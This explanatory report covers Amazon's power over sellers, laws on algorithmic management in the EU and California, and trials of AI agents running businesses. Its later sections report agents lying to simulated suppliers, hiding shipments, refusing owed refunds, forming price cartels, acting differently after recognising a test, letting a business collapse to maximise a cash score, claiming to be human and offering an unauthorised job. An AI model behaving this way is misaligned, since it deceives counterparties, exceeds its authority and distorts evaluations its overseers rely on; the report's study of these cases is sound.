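Independent sellers account for about 60% of the items people buy in Amazon's shops. A US congressional inquiry in 2020 put the number of active sellers at 2.3 million and cited a survey in which 37% had no other source of income. These sellers compete for a place in Amazon's search results and for the "Buy Box", the button that adds an item to a customer's basket. When several sellers offer the same product, software decides whose offer the button selects. Nearly 98% of purchases go through the button, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which sued Amazon in 2023, so a seller who loses it can stay on the site but sell almost nothing.

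The Commission alleges that Amazon took the button away from sellers who charged less on other websites. If so, Amazon's ranking would in effect regulate prices on those websites too. Amazon denies breaking the law and says it only declines to promote bad deals. The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027.

Suspension is a harsher penalty. In *Prime and Punishment* (2018), the journalist Josh Dzieza described a seller of rifle scopes whose products received 16 five-star reviews overnight. He suspected a rival and reported the reviews, but two weeks later Amazon suspended him for manipulating them. Suspended sellers normally have to submit a "plan of action" that explains the cause of the offence and how they will prevent another, which is difficult for those who did nothing wrong. Consultants charge sellers for help with writing these plans. Amazon acted as both accuser and judge, but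 it had a real problem with fraud, and a slower process would have left more customers with fake goods.

Governments have changed Amazon's rules for sellers several times. Until 2019 Amazon could close a German seller's account at once and without explanation. After Germany's competition authority intervened, Amazon agreed to give reasons and, in ordinary cases, 30 days' notice, and it changed its terms for sellers worldwide. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box offer and would show a second offer. In February 2026 the German authority prohibited Amazon from hiding or demoting offers it considered overpriced, except in cases such as profiteering. Amazon said it would appeal. Many sellers cannot afford to leave, but Amazon's power over them does not meet the test for private rule wherever regulators can change its rules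 in this way.

### Are these companies sovereign?

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* (2017) that large platforms were becoming sovereign over functions, such as letting rooms, hailing taxis or settling disputes between buyers and sellers, as a state is sovereign over a territory. His main example was Amazon. He said the platforms had gone from taking part in these markets to setting the terms for everyone else, so people were increasingly subject to corporate control in matters that democratic governments used to regulate.

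In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that power in world politics no longer lay only with states, because the largest technology companies controlled a digital space that governments had not built and did not fully understand. One of his examples was Facebook and Twitter's decision to suspend President Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

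Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied that year in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* that states can tax companies, jail their managers and withdraw their licences. Technology firms have no armies, he argued, and few people are as loyal to them as to their country.

In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked Musk's social network X after the company refused orders to remove accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Starlink at first refused to enforce the block, but it complied within days because the court had frozen its Brazilian bank accounts and the regulator could revoke its licence. X paid its fines, appointed a representative and returned in October.

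Walt's reply works for Brazil because Starlink had money and a licence there, and Brazil could manage without Starlink. Ukraine also has courts and licences, but using them against SpaceX would cut its own army off from the service. The reply is also limited because, if states still control the companies, that control belongs mostly to the United States, where SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have their headquarters. Khan's lost email and, if Reuters' sources are right, the cap on Starshield were uses of American power over foreigners through companies they relied on. Pasquale's account fits Amazon's treatment of its sellers better, because Amazon wrote the rules for its own purposes.

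### Supervising suppliers and building alternatives

Since January 2025, an EU law called the Digital Operational Resilience Act has let European financial supervisors oversee the technology companies that banks and insurers rely on. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information and inspect premises, and can fine a supplier that obstructs them up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Their recommendations about the service are not binding. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using a supplier, though the banks would then need an alternative.

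Britain gave its regulators similar powers over "critical third parties", but only over companies that the Treasury designates. The Treasury had designated none by the time of the Amazon outage. A parliamentary committee asked why, and in January 2026 it complained that there were still no designations more than a year after the rules took effect.

The EU's Digital Markets Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, among other thresholds. These "gatekeepers" may not favour their own products in rankings or use sellers' private data to compete with those sellers. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Its first fines, in April 2025, were far below that maximum, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, but Apple changed its App Store terms within about two months. The law has also made it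 easier to switch away from some gatekeepers' products. After Apple had to offer iPhone users a choice of browser, Mozilla said daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, though from a low base.

Some governments have tried to reduce their dependence on these companies. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by October 2025. It expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million. Email and word processing are relatively easy to replace, but many European governments still buy large-scale computing from American companies, whose "sovereign" services store the data in Europe. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain such data without French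 consent.

Public ownership means a state doesn't depend on a foreign owner, but its systems can still fail. In September 2025 a battery fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon took down 709 public systems, including postal banking and an identity service. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that the government had not backed up elsewhere. Some services took weeks to restore, even though officials had full authority over the building.

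## Algorithmic management spreads and laws respond, 2021 to 2026

By 2024 banks, hospitals and factories were using software to direct and assess their staff, much as Amazon and Uber had done in the 2010s. The European Union and California have since passed laws to limit the practice. These laws mostly allow the software but require a human to check its most serious decisions, so their value depends on whether those checks change the outcome.

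### How many firms use it

In 2024 the OECD surveyed managers in six countries at 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees each. It asked which of fifteen kinds of tool their firms provided for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any purpose | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
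| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also used more of these tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the fifteen, while European firms most often provided three to five. The difference was especially large for intrusive tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), notes that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, against 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

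About 60% of managers told the OECD that the software improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. But nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one worry. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Managers were judging their own work, so their answers are weak evidence that decisions improved. Their worries are more informative, because a manager who cannot follow a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it and may have lost authority to the software.

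### Why the counts differ

Other surveys give much lower figures. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) compares eight of them for Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The table shows six, most of which included questions about scheduling.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
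|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety agency, workplaces, 2024 | Over 41,000 workplaces | Machines or computers automatically allocate tasks, hours or shifts | 9% of workplaces |
| Eurofound, 2024 | 36,644 workers | A computer program determines when they work, to some or a large extent | 10% of workers |
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | 70,316 people | Automatic systems allocate working time with little or no human input | 24% of workers |
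| EU safety agency, workers, 2025 | 28,220 workers | The employer uses digital technology to allocate tasks, hours or shifts | 27% of workers |
| Eurobarometer, 2024 | 26,415 people | Digital technology, including AI, often or always managed schedules in a present or past job | 29% of people |
| OECD, 2024 | Managers in four EU countries | The firm provides any of fifteen kinds of tool | 79% of firms |

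Besides using a broad definition, the OECD counted any firm with a single tool, even a time-tracking program that only follows fixed rules.

The share of firms that use scheduling software can also differ from the share of workers it schedules. Suppose 9 out of 100 firms use it. If those 9 have 40 workers each and the other 91 have 10 each, the software schedules 360 of 1,270 workers, or 28%. Riso and colleagues think something like this explains why few workplaces reported using the software while many workers said they were subject to it.

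None of these figures shows how often software decides alone. AIM-WORK, a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in all 27 member states, comes closest because its questions specified "little or no human input", but a worker who receives a shift on her phone cannot see whether a manager approved it first. The more consequential practices were less common. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the survey, reports that 7% of workers said an automatic system could cancel their shifts because of poor ratings, and 5% said one set their pace. Results varied widely by country, with software allocating tasks to 40% of workers in Poland and 7% in Greece.

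Control was much tighter on online platforms, where people such as freelance programmers and teachers find work and do it remotely. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports on almost 4,000 of these workers in 15 EU countries. Platforms tracked the time of 78% and the screens of 53%. Between 20% and 27% worked through platforms that immediately suspended or dismissed people whose work fell below a set standard. Skilled workers were also closely controlled, with more than half of the software developers under the most intensive combination of controls.

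### What happens to the jobs

In the AIM-WORK data, the average correlation between algorithmic management and worse jobs is very weak. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04 between workers' autonomy and "algorithmic direction", in which software allocates hours and gives instructions. That accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in autonomy between workers. Algorithmic direction had a correlation of 0.03 with stress. Its largest correlation was with night work, at 0.07, probably because such software is common in transport.

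The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that only about 2% of EU workers were under every type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once. These workers had about 0.3 standard deviations less autonomy than the average worker, which would put a typical one at roughly the 38th percentile, and they reported more stress. People who used no digital tools had equally little autonomy, so some of the difference may come from the kind of job.

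Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) later analysed the same survey, looking at each practice separately. Workers had the least discretion where software controlled how they did their tasks and how fast, and the harms tended to accumulate when employers combined several practices. These findings fit the evidence from warehouses better than a single average does. But the data come from one round of interviews, so they cannot show whether the software made these jobs worse or employers introduced it where jobs were already bad.

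Experiments are better at isolating causes but test narrower questions. In one that Riso and colleagues describe, Margalit and Raviv gave 1,500 people on Amazon's online task market identical praise, either from a human manager or from an algorithm. Those praised by the algorithm made less effort and did worse work. However, a study of a German car-parts factory found that algorithmic management helped staff fix manufacturing errors faster, even when the company did little to involve them in introducing it.

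### A right to more than a rubber stamp

EU law has given people some protection against automated decisions since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

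Companies therefore have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and say that the decision was not solely automated. Drivers for Uber and its rival Ola challenged such claims in court in Amsterdam. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. It said that specialists had examined each case and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed anyone. In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account. The court ruled against Ola because no human was involved when the company deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it considered invalid.

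In April 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal reversed the main Uber ruling. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the dismissals or what qualified them to judge the cases, and it called their part "not much more than a purely symbolic act". The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding all the information. It also found that Ola made automated decisions when it gave drivers fraud scores and used profiles of them to assign rides. In October 2023 the district court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber for not explaining enough.

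The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. The same reasoning could apply to an employer whose managers nearly always follow a software vendor's rating of their staff. Both rulings depend on who determined the outcome, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. The weakness of both rulings is that someone has to sue, and the drivers waited more than two years for theirs.

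### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to settle such disputes before they reach a court. It covers software that makes or merely supports decisions about people who work through platforms. Riso and colleagues note that this stops a platform from avoiding the rules by adding a human who makes the decisions in name only.

Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if the worker requests a review, respond within two weeks. It must also appoint people with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. A separate rule makes it easier for workers to claim that they are employees.

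Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had earlier laws on the employment status of platform workers. In Germany the Bundesrat, the upper house, had to urge the government to produce a draft. The legal scholars Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support the Bundesrat's proposal to require food-delivery platforms to employ couriers directly and stop using subcontractors.

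The delay matters because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Until their governments act, workers in most EU countries must rely on older laws such as the data-protection right. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they act.

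### The AI Act at work

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits. An employer using such a system must tell workers beforehand, keep records of how it operates and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The developer must design the system so that those people can understand its limits and override it.

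These duties were due to start in August 2026 but have been delayed until December 2027 (Shaping Tomorrow, *The Manager in the Machine*, 2026). A related rule has barred employers in the EU since February 2025 from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Amazon's fixed thresholds for idle time at Staten Island would probably fall outside it. A worker dismissed by such a program in Europe might still be able to use the data-protection right, because that right covers any fully automated decision, with or without AI. But if a manager had real influence over the dismissal, that right would not apply either.

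Unions can negotiate over the thresholds. Euronews (2025) reported that 23 collective agreements across Europe mentioned algorithmic management, though unions often cannot afford experts to examine the software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils, which give German employees a say in how their workplace operates, may help explain why tight digital control of manual work is less common in Germany than would be expected in a country with such a large manufacturing sector.

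### California tries twice

American workers have no general right to human review. California began by regulating warehouse quotas. Since 2022, warehouse employers there have had to give workers written descriptions of their quotas and may not set quotas that prevent breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide these descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues.

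In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that it would require notices even for harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

The new law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or colleagues' assessments. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) adds that the worker must receive written notice describing the data used and naming a person who can explain the decision. The requirement for other information is the most useful part, because a reviewer who sees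 only the software's figures can do little but agree with them. The word "primarily" may be the weakest part, since an employer could claim that the software was only one of several factors.

Newsom signed three other workplace bills the same day. They restrict AI that infers workers' emotions, prohibit most surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, and require employers to disclose when AI is a main cause of mass layoffs (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Illinois has also required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. But such laws are still rare. The policy adviser Annette Bernhardt says in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that American employers otherwise have "literally no rules of the road" for monitoring and algorithmic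 management.

### When reviewers correct the software

Reviewers often approve almost all of a program's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They were short of time and feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

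That figure alone does not prove that they were failing. Reviewers who overturn 1% of a program's dismissals may be catching every mistake if the program is wrong 1% of the time, but they are missing at least 19 of every 20 mistakes if it is wrong 20% of the time. An employer or regulator can tell the difference only by re-examining a random sample of approved cases, which neither SB 947 nor Article 22 expressly requires.

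Experiments in which the right answer is known avoid this problem. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and gave some of them better AI than others. Those with the better AI made less accurate assessments, because they spent less time on each application and accepted the AI's recommendations more often. Athey, Bryan and Gans had predicted in theory that people would be tempted to rely on better AI in this way. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates without biased advice, but when the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

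Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate with the help of a program that scored the risk to each child. A technical fault sometimes made the program display the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they had their own grounds for doubting a score. They overrode the program even in cases where this required a supervisor's approval.

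These studies support California's requirement that reviewers use information from outside the system. They also suggest that the recruiters' problem will grow as AI improves. None followed managers deciding whether to dismiss real employees, so how well review works in those decisions remains uncertain.

More human judgement does not always help the worker. An observational study of Amazon warehouses, which Riso and colleagues summarise, found that managers corrected errors in the data but also judged workers on their attitude, so workers were supervised in two ways at once. Other workers cannot reach a manager at all. Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford, found that American delivery and ride-hailing drivers had to take pay disputes to a chatbot.

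### The employers' case

Employers argue that these rules cost too much for what they achieve. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of its compliance costs and possible penalties. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, says existing laws on data protection, AI and workplace safety already cover algorithmic management. Platforms add that explaining how they detect fraud would help people commit it.

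Good evidence supports one of their broader points, that human discretion can make decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that began using a computer-scored test to hire people for low-skilled service jobs. Employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test, and managers who more often overruled it hired people who left sooner. But the fairness of a dismissal is harder to measure than how long people stay, and an employer may not lose much by dismissing someone unfairly.

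The staff time needed for review depends mostly on how thorough it is. Amazon's Staten Island warehouse issued roughly 13,000 disciplinary actions in a year. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each one would take about 4,300 hours, or two full-time staff. If reviewers spent two hours on each, speaking to the worker and checking the records, the work would take 13 staff. At two minutes each, one person could finish in under three months, but would probably approve nearly everything.

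## AI agents are given small businesses to run, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 a few AI companies have given an agent a bank balance, an email account and a small business to manage. Most trials took place in simulators, where the top score on the best-known test nearly tripled between November 2025 and September 2026. The trials with real money have gone worse. The businesses were tiny, nearly all had human support, and most lost money.

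### A vending machine in a simulator

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the first of these simulators, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), to see whether a model could keep a long job on course. It chose a business in which each step is easy. The agent orders snacks, sets prices and restocks a machine, thousands of times. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But even the best models failed in some runs. In one, the agent decided that its business had closed and reported the $2 daily fee for the machine's spot to the FBI as a cybercrime.

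In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them orders and moves the deliveries from a storeroom to the vending machine. Sales vary with the weekday, season, weather and price. Suppliers may overcharge, change the terms, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

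| Record holder | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

Much of the difference between models comes from how well they buy. Gemini 3 Pro took the record because it kept negotiating or looking for other suppliers until it got a reasonable price, according to Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. The best models also used their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the start, which the 2025 models had failed to do.

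Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record balances, rising by $822 a month, and at that rate an AI would take almost five years to reach $63,000. If the record instead kept multiplying as it did between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, it would take a little over a year. The straight line fits well so far, but the data cover less than a year of Vending-Bench 2 results.

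Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, came only twelfth, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised that it was in a test and recalled that the paper gave each product a price elasticity and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and wondered whether the businesses it dealt with were real. It bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its suspicions were partly right, since the published description of the test warns of dishonest suppliers. A low score from a model that suspects a test may be a poor guide to how it would run a machine it believed was real, and so may good behaviour under the same conditions.

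### Lies to suppliers and price cartels

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it will be judged solely on its bank balance, and several models responded by cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

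Claude Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda. It was paying $1.35, and its own supplier had refused its request for the $1.00 price. The competitor matched the fake price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

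The lies may have earned more money in the simulator than they would in a real business. A language model plays the suppliers, and the designers of a rival test have criticised this because such a supplier may reward promises that no real one would believe. A real wholesaler could also ask to see an invoice. Models didn't have to lie to do well, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

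In a second version of the test, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. The agents needed only email to coordinate, while the landlords who used RealPage had needed a shared program and pooled data to keep their rents in line. Between real companies, such an agreement would be illegal price-fixing in the United States.

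Opus 5.5, the next version, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An upgrade can remove misconduct or introduce it. Earlier GPT models had been Andon Labs' example of high scores without misconduct, until GPT-6 Sol. A company that puts an agent in charge of purchasing would therefore need to test it again after every upgrade.

### A theme park and a software start-up

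Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate whole companies, built a simulator modelled on the video game RollerCoaster Tycoon. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (2025), the player runs a park of 20 by 20 squares and takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, hiring staff or choosing what to research. Guests then spend the day there, picking a food shop at random when they are hungry. Shops waste surplus stock and close if they have too little. The aim is to make the park as valuable as possible by a fixed date. In late 2025, human players did several times better than the leading language models.

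That result is a year old and the models have since been replaced. In 2026, Skyfall tested newer models on a different benchmark, in which business conditions change. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that they did well on simple tasks but struggled when decisions had long-term consequences. Skyfall sells an alternative to ordinary language models, so it has an interest in finding them weak. The best independent check is a test from Princeton University.

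*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, an invented software company that starts with $1 million and no customers, for 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and server capacity, and negotiates with large clients. It works by writing code that queries the company's databases. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on social media. Spending reduces the bank balance at once, but the benefits may arrive weeks later. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The score is the cash left on the last day, and the simulation ends early if the company runs out of money.

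Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Bankruptcies | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | None (lasted 59 days at most) |
| Fixed rules, no AI model | – | $15.8 million |

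Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and each also went bankrupt at least once. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through its best run, then lost nearly all of it. Because a real company gets only one run, an owner cares about the bad runs as much as the good ones.

The last row of the table shows that a short list of rules beat all the models. The rules kept prices fixed, aimed advertising and development at a few groups of customers, and adjusted server capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the rules, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of them in the simulator and reported the best, while each agent had to learn about the market as it went along. The result shows that a simple strategy could make good money in the simulator, but not that a person could have picked that strategy on the first day.

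The stronger models behaved more like competent managers. In their first weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead far more accurately than three of the weak models. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors were slower to copy, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

However, the simulation scored agents only on their final cash, so an agent could score well without keeping its business going. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then let it fall to zero in the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Both still ended with more cash than they began with. Of the three models, only Fable 5 still had a working business at the end. A board that gave an agent the same target might end the year with plenty of cash but no working business.

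The rankings are also fragile. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them inside their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, instead of a plain interface. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gave earlier figures, in which a Claude model reached $47.15 million and three models beat the rules. All the models also used the same random seed, so they faced a single version of the market.

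By October 2026 there were many more such tests. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents operate vending machines at several sites, lists others that simulate a supermarket, a cross-border shop and four online stores that share a warehouse.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic ran the first well-documented trial with real money, Project Vend, in spring 2025. A Claude agent nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claudius began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

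Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into giving discounts. After one asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, Claudius stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

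Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. The shop had opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks had mostly stopped. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the staff roles together, so the trial cannot show which change helped. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

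The new staff included an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, that was supposed to supervise Claudius. Seymour cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it replaced many of them with refunds and store credit. When Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents also sometimes wrote to each other at length about eternity at night. Both ran on Claude models and had the same weaknesses, which made Seymour a poor check on Claudius.

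When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius also offered a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. Nobody was harmed, because the customers knew about the experiment and Anthropic's staff were watching.

Customers outside Anthropic were harder on the agents. Andon Labs and Anthropic installed a similar kiosk, with its own AI chief executive and $1,000, in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The journalists tried to break it, as some of a real shop's customers would. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism describes the result as financial ruin.

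Andon Labs had seven machines in real workplaces by the summer of 2025. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents coped with small tasks but planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. A year later, some models in the simulator refused to pay refunds they owed. The change may come from newer models, or from simulated customers being unable to complain in person.

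### Agents that hire people

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a shop and a café with staff. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires people. Another agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed a café in Stockholm. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said in a talk that both agents had posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates and hired staff (AI Engineer, 2026).

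The café's running profit fell from zero in March 2026 to a loss of nearly $6,000 within months. The full loss was larger, because that figure leaves out fixed costs. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so without a similar café for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the loss was due to Gemini.

An AI agent running a vending machine can waste its owner's money by over-ordering crisps. An agent that employs people can also harm workers who have no stake in the experiment, by drawing up a bad rota or dismissing someone unfairly. The EU's AI Act treats such uses of AI as high-risk. Once California's SB 947 takes effect, Andon Labs will not be able to leave discipline or dismissals to Luna alone, though Luna could still hire people.

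Although the suppliers and customers in the simulator were imaginary, the lies they were told are a reason to watch these workplaces closely. A model that invents a price history to get cheaper soda might also mislead a job applicant about pay. That is a guess, and two small workplaces run by a company that wants its experiment to go well are unlikely to show whether it is right.

### Fifteen start-ups and twelve sales

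Luna and Claudius were given a place to trade. In a newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Their ideas include same-day funeral programmes, a translation service and a site called Santa Picked Up.

In early December 2026 all fifteen businesses on the site were losing money. They had made 12 sales between them, and ten had made none. Their losses ranged from $18 to $503 and added up to $2,742. These are running totals for new businesses, and most human founders would also lose money at first, so it is too early to call the trial a failure.

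The simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench comes with a stream of passers-by who already want a drink, so an agent can make $15,000 by buying cheaply and keeping the shelves full. The fifteen start-ups had to find their own customers, an ability Vending-Bench does not measure. CEO-Bench tests it through advertising channels with hidden success rates, and most models failed there.

### Three businesses that Skyfall bought

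Skyfall avoided having to find first customers by buying companies that already had some. Its founders include Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, who sold an earlier AI company, Maluuba, to Microsoft in 2017. In July 2026 they announced plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and try to double its revenue within six months. Pasupalak spoke of automating businesses worth tens of millions of dollars as early as 2027.

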